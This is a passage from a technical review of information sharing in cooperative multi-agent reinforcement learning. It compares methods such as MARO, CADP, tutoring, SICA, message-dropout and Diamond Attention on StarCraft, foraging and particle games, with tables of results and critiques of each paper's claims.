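| MAIC | 63.8 | 51.9 | 38.6 |
| True state | 64.8 | 56.4 | 40.1 |
| LMAC | 67.9 | 58.0 | 42.2 |

Most of the methods did no better than a team that sent nothing, and full sharing, TarMAC and SMS did far worse than that team. LMAC beat QMIX by 6 to 10 points, more than twice the standard error of the difference for each kind of unit. Its lead over QMIX with the true state was only 2 to 3 points and could be chance. Unlike the other methods, LMAC was also given a written explanation of every feature and 5,000 recorded episodes for designing its program.

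Zhao and colleagues found the opposite in the same game, with full sharing giving the highest reward for all three kinds of units. They trained with IPPO and MAPPO and reported reward instead of wins, while Bae and colleagues built their method on QMIX and stopped at 3 million steps. These differences make the exact cause hard to isolate, but the two results together show that the harm in the table does not come from the task alone.

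Bae and colleagues tested LMAC in foraging on an 8x8 grid with two agents and an 11x11 grid with six, all with a sight range of one square. They report that LMAC learned faster than the other methods and that its final performance was close to that of QMIX given the true state.

### When sharing makes the problem tractable

Pynadath and Tambe showed that free communication moves the team's problem from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete, which is still too hard for large problems. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, asked what else a team needs. Their answer is a condition called $\gamma$-observability. Take any two different beliefs $b$ and $b'$ about the state, each a list of probabilities. The team's joint observations must then differ in distribution by at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the difference between the beliefs:

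$$\lVert \mathbb O^\top b-\mathbb O^\top b'\rVert_1\ \ge\ \gamma\,\lVert b-b'\rVert_1,$$

where $\mathbb O$ contains the probability of each joint observation in each state.

The problem remains PSPACE-hard with sharing alone or with this condition alone. With both, Liu and Zhang give algorithms for several standard patterns of sharing, including full sharing and sharing everything with a delay of one step. Their running time is quasi-polynomial, growing faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. The algorithms work because informative observations make old ones redundant, so agents can forget all but a short stretch of their shared history.

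These guarantees cover equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone. An equilibrium can still be worse than the team's best joint policy. In the Climb Game, both agents choosing action 2 is an equilibrium with a payoff of 7, but the best payoff is 11. Finding the best joint policy is harder, because even a single step can be NP-hard if agents hold private information. With full sharing, nothing is private, and the guarantee extends to the team's best policy. With a one-step delay, the guarantee extends that far only under extra conditions, such as a reward that is the sum of separate rewards for each agent. A task where two agents must load a food item together doesn't meet that condition.

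Foraging with limited sight and the warehouse also fail $\gamma$-observability. If no agent sees a food item, the joint observation is the same wherever the item lies, so $\gamma$ is 0. The running time would be impractical in any case. For learning an equilibrium, the bound is

$$(AO)^{C\gamma^{-4}\log\frac{SHO}{\gamma\epsilon}}\log\frac1{\delta},$$

where $A$, $O$ and $S$ are the numbers of joint actions, joint observations and states, $H$ is the length of an episode, $\epsilon$ is the allowed error, $\delta$ is the probability of failure and $C$ is a constant. With $\gamma=0.1$, the factor $\gamma^{-4}$ multiplies the exponent by 10,000.

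### What theory proves about learning to communicate

Agents that choose what to share face a harder problem than agents that share in a fixed pattern. *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (Liu, You and Zhang, 2026) studies teams that maximise reward minus a penalty for messages. Each agent shares some information by a fixed rule and can choose to share more.

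Their positive results require that, under the fixed rule, every agent knows what the agents who influence it knew. Without this "quasi-classical" structure, the problem is PSPACE-hard even with informative observations, because agents may never share the missing information if messages carry a high penalty. Even with this structure, the problem is NP-hard if an agent's decision to share can depend on its private information, because silence then also carries information. If A speaks only when the food is on the right, B can conclude from silence that it is on the left, so A's rule for speaking and B's rule for listening have to match.

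Liu, You and Zhang therefore let agents decide what to share using only information that all agents have. An agent can still send private readings, but it cannot choose which ones to send based on their values. With this restriction, they prove that planning and learning take quasi-polynomial time for several fixed sharing rules, provided that observations are informative and some further conditions hold. These guarantees do not cover the gates of IC3Net, ATOC and I2C, which use an agent's private observation or memory. They also exclude a rule as simple as "report a requested shelf when you see one", because it depends on what the agent privately observes.

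The algorithm was tested on two small games, with 20 runs per setting. All agents shared everything after a one-step delay, and could share more information without the delay for a penalty. The table gives the average return minus the penalties for messages.

| Game and length | No extra sharing | Cost 0.1 | Cost 0.05 | Cost 0.01 | Free full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger, 10 steps | 3.31 | 3.37 | 3.51 | 3.69 | 3.87 |
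| Grid, 4 steps | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Grid, 10 steps | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.03 | 0.15 |

Liu, You and Zhang conclude that agents share more and get better results when the penalty for communicating is lower. That holds in Dec-Tiger and the short grid game, but in the 10-step grid game, full sharing with no penalty gave the worst result, with a standard deviation of 0.19 between runs. Extra information without a penalty cannot lower the best possible return, so the algorithm must have missed good policies.

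## Acting without messages after training with them

Radio links can fail completely, and some teams have to work in silence, so several methods let agents share information during training and then prepare them to act without messages.

Without that preparation, a team can do worse than one that never shared observations. Santos and colleagues trained agents on every teammate's observation, then replaced each observation that failed to arrive with zeros. In their modified 15x15 foraging game, QMIX scored 0.25 this way, compared with 0.55 for agents that only ever used their own observations. The zeros may have lowered the score further, because the game encodes an object out of sight as (−1, −1, 0), so three zeros look like an object in the corner of a field of view.

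### MARO predicts the observations that do not arrive

Santos and colleagues call their setting hybrid execution. At each step, agent $i$ receives teammate $j$'s observation with probability $p_{ij}$, which the agents don't know in advance. The team shares every observation when every $p_{ij}$ is 1 and none when every $p_{ij}$ is 0.

Their method, MARO, trains the actors under full sharing. With IQL and QMIX, which have no actors, it trains the networks that compute each agent's action values in the same way. Alongside them, it trains a predictor, a recurrent network that takes in all agents' observations at step $t$ and outputs a normal distribution for how each observation will change by the next step. The predictor minimises

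$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta\big(\Delta_t^i\mid o_t^{1:n},h_t\big),\qquad \Delta_t^i=o_{t+1}^i-o_t^i,$$

where $o_t^{1:n}$ stands for all $n$ observations and $h_t$ for the predictor's memory. The loss is small when the predictor gave a high probability to the change that really happened. Rewards play no part in it.

When the team acts, each agent runs its own copy of the predictor:

1. It adds the predicted changes to its previous list of everyone's observations, which gives a guess at the current list.
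2. It overwrites the guess with its own observation and with any others that have arrived.
3. Its actor chooses an action from the completed list.
4. The completed list goes back into the predictor for the next step.

After a few steps without messages, the predictor is working from its own earlier guesses, so errors can build up. If it predicts a teammate's move correctly 90 per cent of the time, it has only a 35 per cent chance of getting ten steps in a row right.

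Two tests by Santos and colleagues fit this picture. In one, each link drew a random probability of delivering a message and kept it for the whole episode. In the other, it drew a new one every five steps. On average, the same share of messages arrived in both, but long silences were rarer in the second. MARO's return was higher in the second test for 20 of the 24 combinations of task and algorithm, and the four exceptions all came from the same task.

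### What MARO recovers

In the main experiments, all links shared one probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 for each episode, so about half of the messages arrived. The table shows average returns with QMIX over three training runs. Returns are negative because they mostly measure distance from the goal. In HearSee, one agent knows a landmark's position but not its own, and the other sees both agents but not the landmark. In the SpreadXY games, each agent sees only one coordinate of its own and a teammate's position. In SpreadBlindfold, three agents cannot see one another.

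| Task | No sharing | MARO | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HearSee | −62.2 | −28.8 | −23.6 |
| SpreadXY, 2 agents | −177.8 | −145.7 | −138.6 |
| SpreadXY, 4 agents | −1,132.6 | −850.0 | −796.9 |
| SpreadBlindfold | −416.1 | −382.3 | −376.4 |

MARO closed between 82 and 87 per cent of the gap between no sharing and full sharing in these four games. Part of that improvement comes from the messages that did arrive. Every episode also started with one guaranteed exchange of observations, whatever the probability of sharing afterwards. In HearSee the landmark never moves, so that exchange gives the second agent everything it needs for the rest of the episode. Santos and colleagues report that MARO at $p=0$ did at least as well as agents trained without sharing, but only MARO's agents had that first exchange.

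The results in foraging were less favourable. The next table gives results for the modified 15x15 game. "Message dropout" is an earlier technique that hides random observations during training and replaces them with zeros. "MARO with dropout" also hides random observations, but replaces them with predictions.

| Algorithm | No sharing | Zeros for missing data | Message dropout | MARO | MARO with dropout | Full sharing |
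|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| QMIX | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| IPPO | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| MAPPO | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

With IQL and QMIX, plain MARO did worse than agents that never shared. Santos and colleagues think the networks did badly because they never had to rely on predictions in training. Adding dropout fixed this, but message dropout that replaced missing messages with zeros did just as well, so with these two algorithms the benefit seems to come from practice with missing messages rather than from the predictor. With IPPO and MAPPO, dropout ruined training, and plain MARO did 0.02 to 0.06 better than no sharing but 0.07 worse than full sharing. Santos and colleagues treat dropout as a setting to tune for each task, which is reasonable, but a designer cannot know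 beforehand which version will work.

IQL with message dropout also beat IQL with full sharing, although it received only about half of the messages.

### Weighting the predictor's errors by the critic's judgement

MARO's predictor learns equally from every step, including steps on which agents explored at random or followed a policy they have since abandoned. Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, multiply the loss at each step by a weight:

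$$w_t=\frac{\tilde w_t}{\operatorname{mean}(\tilde w)},\qquad \tilde w_t=\max\big(0,\;1+\lambda \hat A_t\big).$$

Here $\hat A_t$ is the critic's estimate of the chosen action's advantage, and $\lambda$ is 1 in all their experiments. Advantages of 1, 0 and −1 give raw weights of 2, 1 and 0, so steps that went badly have no effect on the predictor.

The argument for this is that training makes actions with a positive advantage more frequent, so the predictor should prepare for them. Kafadar and colleagues derive a first approximation of how one policy update changes the predictor's loss. It multiplies each step's loss by 1 plus the product of the advantage and a factor that varies between steps. They replace that factor with the constant $\lambda$ and call the result a heuristic.

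The weights apply to whole time steps, so all features within a step count equally. In the food example, A's lamp would still count as much as the food's side. The method therefore doesn't measure how much an error in a particular prediction hurts the team's performance. The second critic in SMPE² is meant to capture something closer to this with its gates.

The tests used MAPPO and the particle games from MARO's paper, without foraging or the warehouse. The table gives average returns.

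| Task | MARO, no messages | Value-aware, no messages | MARO, 20% arrive | Value-aware, 20% arrive | Full sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HearSee | −102.6 | −37.5 | −35.9 | −26.3 | −24.3 |
| SpreadXY, 2 agents | −213.8 | −188.9 | −171.4 | −163.5 | −153.8 |
| SpreadXY, 4 agents | −1,264.4 | −1,133.6 | −981.7 | −937.0 | −834.4 |
| SpreadBlindfold | −422.0 | −424.6 | −421.5 | −423.5 | −423.4 |
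| SpeakerListener | −27.0 | −27.4 | −26.6 | −29.0 | −27.2 |

Kafadar and colleagues report an average improvement of more than 20 per cent on the tasks where MARO deteriorates. Most of it comes from HearSee, where the return without messages improved by 63 per cent, compared with 10 to 12 per cent in the two SpreadXY games. With four agents in SpreadXY, the value-aware team without messages scored about the same as the agents that Santos and colleagues trained with MAPPO and no sharing (−1,116.9), so the weighting roughly offset the harm of training with messages. In the last two tasks, losing all messages did not hurt performance even without the weighting.

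HearSee's score of −37.5 is surprisingly good for a team that never communicates, given that agents trained alone with MAPPO scored −70.5. So Kafadar and colleagues probably kept MARO's guaranteed exchange at the start of each episode.

The comparison also changes both the weighting and the training data. MARO's predictor learns from batches of 32 drawn from 5,000 stored examples, while the value-aware predictor learns from the ten most recent examples, because the advantages are computed for that batch. Fresher data alone would make the predictor follow the current policy more closely. Training the unweighted predictor on the same recent batches would separate the two effects.

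### What no predictor can recover

A guess is a function of what the agent has seen, done and received. If $h_i$ stands for all of that, the smallest average squared error that any predictor of teammate $j$'s observation can reach is

$$\min_f\ \mathbb E\,\lVert o_j-f(h_i)\rVert^2=\mathbb E\big[\operatorname{Var}(o_j\mid h_i)\big].$$

The best guess is the average of the observations that are still possible given $h_i$, and the remaining squared error is their variance. In the food example, with the side coded as 0 or 1, B's mean squared error cannot fall below 0.25. A larger network or a different weighting of the loss does not lower this limit. The same limit applies to SMPE², which infers teammates' information instead of receiving it.

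A guess can also do harm if the actor treats it as a fact. Suppose B can either take a sure reward of 0.8 or go for the food, which is worth 1. B should go for the food if it has A's message and otherwise take the 0.8, since guessing the side earns only 0.5 on average. An actor trained under full sharing has only seen true readings, so it has learned that going for the food always earns 1. When it receives a guess, nothing marks it as one, so B goes for the food and averages 0.5. This may partly explain why, in foraging with IQL and QMIX, MARO did worse than agents that never shared. But when Santos and colleagues tested message dropout with flags that mark missing observations, the flags made almost no difference in foraging.

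How much a predictor can help depends on how long a report stays true. In cooperative foraging with two agents, a food item stays in place until both agents load it, so one report from A is enough if B remembers it. In the warehouse, each delivery brings a new random request. With one request among 48 shelves, a robot's best guess at the requested shelf is right about once in 48 tries, even if it knows its teammates' habits well. A predictor could still help with traffic, because a loaded robot takes a fairly predictable route to the goal squares. Nobody has tested MARO or its value-aware version in the warehouse.

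### Closing the channel during training

A team can learn to stop needing messages instead of predicting the missing ones. *Is Centralized Training with Decentralized Execution Framework Centralized Enough for MARL?* (2023) introduced Centralized Advising and Decentralized Pruning (CADP). During training, agents ask one another for advice through an attention network and use the answers to choose actions. Pruning then gradually restricts this exchange until each agent relies only on its own information. The paper reports that CADP, combined with several underlying algorithms, outperformed earlier methods in StarCraft and simulated football.

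In CADP, the same network has to learn from shared information and then keep up its performance as that information disappears. Wojtala, Stefańczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this makes learning harder as training goes on. They also point out that CADP's agents share only their current inputs, not what they remember.

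Takayama and Fujita (2026), in *CtoD-MAT*, also move a team from centralised to decentralised control, using a curriculum in which a "mediator" module sets the pace. They tested it in StarCraft and report competitive policies, including on coordination tasks that are difficult for standard methods with centralised training.

### Tutoring: copying an informed teacher

Wojtala and colleagues keep the informed team and the independent team in separate networks, and train both at the same time.

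The teacher, POTIE, extends the QMIX agent. Each agent's recurrent network summarises its history as $h_i$. A transformer takes the summaries of all agents and returns a correction $z_i$ for each. Each agent then computes its action values $\hat Q_i$ from $h_i+z_i$. The transformer's last layer starts at zero, so the agents begin as ordinary QMIX agents and information from teammates enters gradually.

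The student has the same structure without the transformer, so it depends only on its own history $\tau_i$. It learns to pick the action that the teacher rates highest:

$$L_i=-\log \pi_\theta(a_i^*\mid\tau_i),\qquad a_i^*=\arg\max_a \hat Q_i(\tau,a),$$

where $\tau$ contains the histories of all agents. Earlier methods made students copy all of the teacher's action values by minimising the squared error. Wojtala and colleagues argue that copying only the best action is easier, and in their tests it worked visibly better.

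Copying has a weakness called the imitation gap. Suppose B must choose between the sure 0.8 and the food before A has seen which side the food is on. The teacher goes for the food, because A's information will arrive in time, and earns 1. The student copies this choice but doesn't get A's information, so it has to guess the side and averages 0.5. B's best policy without that information is to take the 0.8, but the teacher never demonstrates it.

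Wojtala and colleagues use two corrections. One changes who acts in training. At step $t$, the whole team follows the teacher with probability

$$p_t=\max\big(\epsilon,\ \epsilon^{\,t/T}\big)$$

and otherwise follows the student. For StarCraft, $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $T$ is about three quarters of the training time, so halfway to $T$ the teacher acts in only 10 per cent of steps. Both networks then learn from the situations that the student gets into.

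The other correction changes how the teacher estimates the value of a next step. Half the time, the estimate uses the student's choice of action. In the example, going for the food is then worth $\tfrac12\cdot1+\tfrac12\cdot0.5=0.75$ to the teacher. This is less than the sure reward of 0.8, so the teacher takes the sure reward and the student learns to do the same. The correction is only partial. If the sure reward were 0.7, the teacher would still go for the food, although B would do better to take the sure reward when acting without messages.

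The table gives final win rates in per cent over five runs. Zerg 10 against 11 is a SMACv2 map.

| Task | QMIX, no messages | CADP | Student | Teacher, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 56.2 | 79.0 | 90.5 | 85.6 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 18.1 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 84.8 |
| Zerg 10 against 11 | 24.5 | 14.9 | 27.9 | 34.8 |
| Hallway | 9.7 | 12.4 | 80.4 | 96.1 |

Giving up messages lowered the student's win rate by 7 to 22 points on three of the four tasks. The student's lead on 3s5z_vs_3s6z is within the spread between runs. On 6h_vs_8z, the student's win rate had a standard deviation of 32 points, and the corrections hurt more than they helped. CADP's scores may be too low because they come from its competitors, who tuned one of its settings on two easier maps.

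The most interesting result is on Hallway, which teams needed messages to solve in the tests by Guan and colleagues. Wojtala and colleagues tried thirteen algorithms whose agents act without messages, and none solved it. Their student did, though its score varied by 22 points between runs, and many other settings of the schedule worked in only about three runs out of five. So messages in Hallway are needed for learning but not for acting. The agents have to reach the goal at the same moment, and an agent with a memory can count steps and enter at a time the team settled on in training. No agent has to know where the others are, so the limit on prediction doesn't apply.

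On the simpler StarCraft maps, students that copied the teacher without any corrections usually matched it, and students of MASIA and MAIC mostly matched their teachers too. This suggests that messages on those maps also help mainly during learning.

Foraging appears only in the paper's appendix, as the task 2s-10x10-4p-2f. All methods succeeded, including plain QMIX, though the teacher learned the most slowly. Food levels went up to 2 and agent levels up to 3, so many agents could load an item alone. The task therefore can't show a benefit from sharing information or harm from losing it.

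### Regenerating what teammates would have sent

Liu, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *Tacit Learning with Adaptive Information Selection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, combine a gradual transition with a filter on the agent's own history. Their method, SICA, changes the agents' networks and leaves the rest of QMIX as it is. It has three parts:

1. A selection block takes the agent's most recent observations and actions. A gate scales them, and a recurrent layer whose parameters depend on the input decides how much of each step to keep in memory. The result is a summary $h_i$.
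2. A communication block, used only in training, applies attention to the teammates' summaries and produces the shared information $v_i$.
3. A regeneration block estimates $v_i$ from the agent's own history. Its estimate is $\hat v_i$.

The agent computes its action values from $h_i$ and the mixture

$$\bar v_i=\alpha(t)\,v_i+(1-\alpha(t))\,\hat v_i .$$

The weight $\alpha$ should fall smoothly from 1 to 0 over training, so that by the end the agent uses only its own estimate. The formula in Liu and colleagues' paper instead rises from 0 to 2. They presumably meant the usual cosine schedule, $\alpha(t)=\tfrac12\big(1+\cos(\pi t/t_{\max})\big)$.

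An alignment loss, the average of $(\hat v_i-v_i)^2$ across agents, trains the estimate. The weight of this loss in the total loss increases at a set point in training. The regeneration block also receives teammates' observations at first, but these are gradually removed during training.

On all six StarCraft maps tested, with three runs each, SICA beat QMIX and two methods that send messages while acting. It scored 0.85 and 0.67 on the two football scenarios, against 0.61 and 0.40 for QMIX with attention-based messages. It also beat CADP on SMACv2. SICA did worse when it trained without shared information, when that information was removed abruptly near the end of training instead of gradually, and when an ordinary recurrent network replaced the selection block.

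These comparisons don't show what SICA loses by giving up messages, because Liu and colleagues did not test a SICA team that keeps the true $v_i$ while acting. They also did not test SICA on foraging or the warehouse. They describe an improvement from combining SICA with MADDPG, but their reported numbers for the combination are lower than plain MADDPG's in all three games, for example 725 against 831 in predator-prey. The spreads are wide enough that the difference could be chance.

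To check the regeneration, they mapped the true and the regenerated information and found that the two clouds of points had similar shapes. This does not show that an agent's estimate is right in a given situation, because an estimator that picked a true value at random from some other moment would produce the same cloud. A better test would compare the average alignment error on new episodes with the error of a constant guess.

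Liu and colleagues note that the regeneration block may struggle when agents' observations or paths differ greatly, a limitation that follows from the limit on prediction. Teammates also have the most new information to share in those cases.

Related methods differ mainly in what they build from local information. *MA²E* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a masked auto-encoder, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of its input, to infer global information from an agent's own observations. *Learning to Interact in World Latent for Team Coordination* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains an "interactive world latent", a learned representation meant to help agents coordinate despite incomplete observations. AIM (Wu and colleagues) reconstructs teammates' views and filters them by accuracy and relevance. These views contain only what both agents can see, so they leave out food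 that only the teammate sees.

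## How shared information can make a team worse

In the StarCraft tests by Bae and colleagues, a team with full sharing did far worse than a team without messages. More information provably cannot lower the best achievable return, but the proof assumes that the team finds its best policy and that each agent can follow its own policy. Training often breaks both assumptions. Extra inputs slow learning, messages can make the updates noisier, and agents that run the same network may all choose the same action. Teammates with different roles can also fill each other's inputs with facts that only the sender needs.

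### Too many inputs

In the food example, nine useless bits raised the number of rows B had to learn from 2 to 1,024. *Message-Dropout* (Kim, Cho and Sung, 2019) reports a similar effect with neural networks in a pursuit game, where agents on a grid must surround two evaders. Each pursuer observes 147 numbers, so with eight pursuers, full sharing gives each one 1,029 more. Pursuers that received all of this caught fewer evaders than pursuers that received nothing from their teammates.

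The remedy, message-dropout, replaces each teammate's whole observation with zeros with a fixed probability during training, but never the agent's own. When the team acts, every agent receives all its teammates' observations, and the network multiplies its weights on them by 1 minus the drop rate, which keeps their average influence about the same as in training. A drop rate of 0 means full sharing, and a rate of 1 means no sharing.

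Over seven training runs, dropout rates of 0.2 to 0.3 worked best and clearly beat both extremes. Message-dropout also works in a critic. In a game where several agents have to catch food together, agents with separate critics learned fastest at first, but MADDPG with message-dropout learned almost as fast early on and ended far ahead of them.

Message-dropout hides observations at random, regardless of how useful they are. Its benefit seems to come largely from protecting the agent's own observation, which makes up only an eighth of the input in a team of eight. When Kim and colleagues hid the agent's own observation as well, training became slower than with full sharing. In the larger tasks, learning failed when the network took in all observations as one joined list but succeeded when separate layers processed the agent's own observation first, a change that requires no filter.

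Training with missing messages also prepared the agents for broken links. With half the links broken, they did better than agents trained with full sharing or with none. With every link broken, agents trained without sharing did best. At a drop rate of 0.2, an agent with seven teammates loses all seven messages only about once in 78,000 samples, so it gets almost no practice at acting alone. But message-dropout ruined the training of IPPO and MAPPO in the foraging tests by Santos and colleagues.

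A designer can instead choose what to share. In *What Kind of Information Is Needed?*, Sakagami and Takadama (2025) trained five agents to cover five goals and varied what each agent's critic received from teammates. The table gives average success rates over 31 runs, in per cent.

| The critic receives from teammates | Agents see everyone | Agents see two neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.6 | 51.0 |
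| All observations | 36.9 | 67.7 |
| All actions | 73.6 | 51.9 |
| All observations and actions | 63.9 | 70.1 |
| Observations and actions of selected agents | 71.6 | 75.0 |

When agents see everyone, each observation contains the agent's own position and the relative positions of five goals and four teammates, or 20 numbers. The four teammates' observations add 80 numbers, all of which the critic could calculate from its own 20 by subtraction. Sharing only these observations gave the lowest score, although it was less than two standard errors below sharing nothing. Sharing the teammates' actions, which are new information, helped. With a restricted view the pattern reversed, probably because a critic can make little use of a teammate's action without the teammate's position.

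In Sakagami and Takadama's results, sharing all actions did slightly better than selective sharing when agents saw everyone. With the restricted view, selective sharing led by 4.9 points, which is about one standard error. These results don't fully support their ranking of selective sharing first in both settings. They kept the selection fixed throughout training and suggest adapting it as learning proceeds.

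### Noisier updates

Lyu and colleagues proved that a centralised critic's updates vary at least as much as a local critic's. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Reducing Variance Caused by Communication in Decentralized Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the comparison to critics that exchange messages during training, while the actors never communicate. In many such methods, a network draws each message at random from a distribution. The same situation can then produce different messages and different critic values. Compared with a centralised critic, this adds

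$$\mathbb E\Big[\operatorname{Var}\big(Q_i(h_i,a_i,m_{-i})\mid \mathbf h,\mathbf a\big)\,\lVert\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\rVert^2\Big]$$

to the variance of the updates, where $m_{-i}$ stands for the teammates' messages. If a situation is worth 10 and the critic rates it 9 after one draw and 11 after another, the average update is correct, but single updates scatter more. Zhu and colleagues also prove that the variance cannot be lower than a centralised critic's when errors in decoding the messages add noise.

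Both proofs assume that messages contain everything the teammates know, apart from that noise. A message that leaves something out can lower the variance, just as blocking some of a critic's inputs does. The proofs also assume that the critic has learned the correct values. Teammates that are still learning add another difficulty, because the network that produces their messages changes with every update and the receiver's critic has to adjust to the changes.

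The first correction subtracts a baseline, a reference value that depends on the messages:

$$b_i^*(h_i,m_{-i})=\frac{\mathbb E_{a_i}\big[Q_i(h_i,a_i,m_{-i})\,S\big]}{\mathbb E_{a_i}[S]},\qquad S=\lVert\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\rVert^2.$$

The baseline is the average value of the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely the agent is to take each one. Suppose an agent has two equally likely actions. After one message the critic rates them 10 and 9, and after another it rates them 1 and 0. Without a baseline, the first message leads to much larger updates. The baselines are 9.5 and 0.5, so in both cases the better action gets +0.5 and the worse one gets −0.5. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged because the baseline does not depend on the action the agent took.

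The second correction addresses a mismatch between a critic that uses messages and an actor that doesn't. It penalises the KL divergence between the actor's action probabilities and a softmax of the critic's values. The penalty draws the actor towards actions with a high average value when it is averaged over messages. It should therefore avoid the imitation gap that arises when a student copies the best action of a teacher that has more information.

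Zhu and colleagues added both corrections to IPPO with communicating critics and to GAAC, which uses G2ANet's attention in the critic. The table shows how much the gradient's size varied across eight runs, in hundredths.

| Task | MAPPO | IPPO with messages | Corrected | GAAC | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1o_10b_vs_1r | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 1.76 | 0.49 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 1.09 | 0.81 |
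| 5m_vs_6m | 2.40 | 2.14 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 1.81 | 1.57 | 0.90 | 6.28 | 0.40 |
| Traffic, medium | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.11 | 0.04 |
| Traffic, hard | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.67 | <0.01 |

The corrections lowered the spread in all twelve comparisons. The evidence that messages had raised the spread is weaker, since IPPO with messages had a larger spread than MAPPO on only three of the six tasks. The spread also differs from the variance in the theorem because it compares whole runs, and gradients shrink anyway once a policy has settled.

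The win rates are better evidence that the corrections help. Both methods won more often with the corrections on all four StarCraft maps, and corrected IPPO beat every other method on three of them. Removing either correction lowered performance, except on 6h_vs_8z, where GAAC did better without the KL term.

### Identical agents that choose the same item

Agents of the same kind often run copies of one network so that each learns from the others' experience. Copies that receive the same input produce the same action probabilities. Suppose two level-1 agents receive the same list, with one level-1 item on the left and another equally far away on the right. Each item is half of the food, and the agents get one try. If the network goes left with probability $p$, the agents split up with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the expected return is

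$$0.5+p(1-p).$$

This is highest at $p=0.5$, where it equals 0.75. If both agents always take the likelier action, they choose the same item and get 0.5. Two agents with separate networks could learn to choose different items and get 1.

Sending observations does not help here because each agent receives a copy of what it already has. A learned filter does not help either because the shared network computes the same gates and attention weights for both agents.

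Sharing information can also create this problem. Suppose agent A sees only the left item and agent B sees only the right one. Without messages, they earn a return of 1 if each goes to the item it sees. If they instead act only on a pooled summary of both observations, their inputs are identical and the return is again at most 0.75. Giving each actor its own observation alongside the summary can avoid this.

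Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, break such ties with random numbers. Their method, Diamond Attention, works as follows at every step:

1. Each agent draws a random number between 0 and 1 and sends it to the whole team.
2. Each agent sets its attention weight to exactly 0 for every teammate with a lower number. Its attention to the items or other tasks stays complete.
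3. The shared network chooses each agent's action from what remains.

If A draws 0.7 and B draws 0.3, A attends only to the items, while B also attends to A. Their inputs differ, so a single network can learn to go left when it has no teammate to attend to and right otherwise. The agents draw new numbers at the next step, but by then they stand on different squares, so their positions can distinguish them.

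Patil and colleagues tested this in a game where two agents earn a reward only if they choose different actions. Diamond Attention always succeeded. MAPPO, QMIX, IPPO and Diamond Attention without its mask succeeded half the time when the agents sampled their actions and never when they took the most likely one. Replacing the mask with ordinary dropout gave the same result. Dropout also makes the agents' inputs differ, but neither agent knows which inputs the other's network has dropped, so they cannot agree on which of them takes which action.

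The Multi-Agent Transformer also always succeeded, because its agents choose one after another in a fixed order. Giving each agent a fixed identity number would also break the tie. Random numbers work without an order or identities, but the agents need a working channel at every step.

Exact ties are rare in foraging and the warehouse, where agents stand on different squares. In a foraging game with four agents and food that reappears at random places, Patil and colleagues found that the network did about as well without the mask. But when they trained a team on one StarCraft map and tested it on a larger one, it won 49.7 per cent of battles with the mask and none without it.

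Despite that gain, the team's win rate on the training map was lower with the mask (83 per cent) than without it (100 per cent). Patil and colleagues partly attribute the drop to a simplified final layer, but the version without the mask apparently used the same layer, which suggests that the mask itself was responsible. The method also has trouble breaking larger ties. Training did not converge with five agents and five actions, where random play succeeds in only 3.8 per cent of tries.

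### Teammates with different roles

Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*, asked whether the value of communication depends on how differently the agents behave. One of their measures is the overlap between two agents' fields of view, averaged over all pairs. A small overlap means the agents follow different paths. The researchers trained StarCraft teams with and without communication, giving each agent its own network. With communication, each agent also received the average of its teammates' observations. The table gives the average reward over eight runs, out of a maximum of 20.

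| Map | Overlap | Halfway, no messages | Halfway, messages | End, no messages | End, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4m_vs_5m | 0.47 | 10.1 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| 1c1s1z_vs_1c1s3z | 0.40 | 15.9 | 15.7 | 17.9 | 18.1 |
| 4m_vs_3z | 0.37 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 19.3 | 19.4 |
| 4m_vs_4z | 0.32 | 13.2 | 15.9 | 17.1 | 18.3 |
| 1s1m1h1M_vs_4z | 0.25 | 16.0 | 13.2 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 0.21 | 12.9 | 12.4 | 16.4 | 15.5 |

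Messages hurt the team on the two maps with the least overlap and helped or made little difference on the other four. Hu and colleagues advise against communication when the overlap is below 30 per cent.

The same pattern appeared without any messages when the agents' sight range changed. On 3s_vs_5z, where the overlap is small, the final reward fell from 17.5 with a range of 6 to 12.1 with a range of 18. On 4m_vs_5m, it rose from 10.4 to 11.1. A wider view cannot lower the best possible reward, so the agents on 3s_vs_5z must have failed to learn to use it in the available training time.

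Surprisingly, messages help most where teammates already see much the same things. The averaging may partly explain this. StarCraft observations describe other units relative to the observing unit, so averaging two distant agents' observations mixes positions measured from different places. Nearby agents measure from almost the same place, so their average is easier to use. Hu and colleagues also derive an error bound in which communication reduces the error caused by differences between agents' situations but slows learning by adding inputs. The bound does not show which effect is larger.

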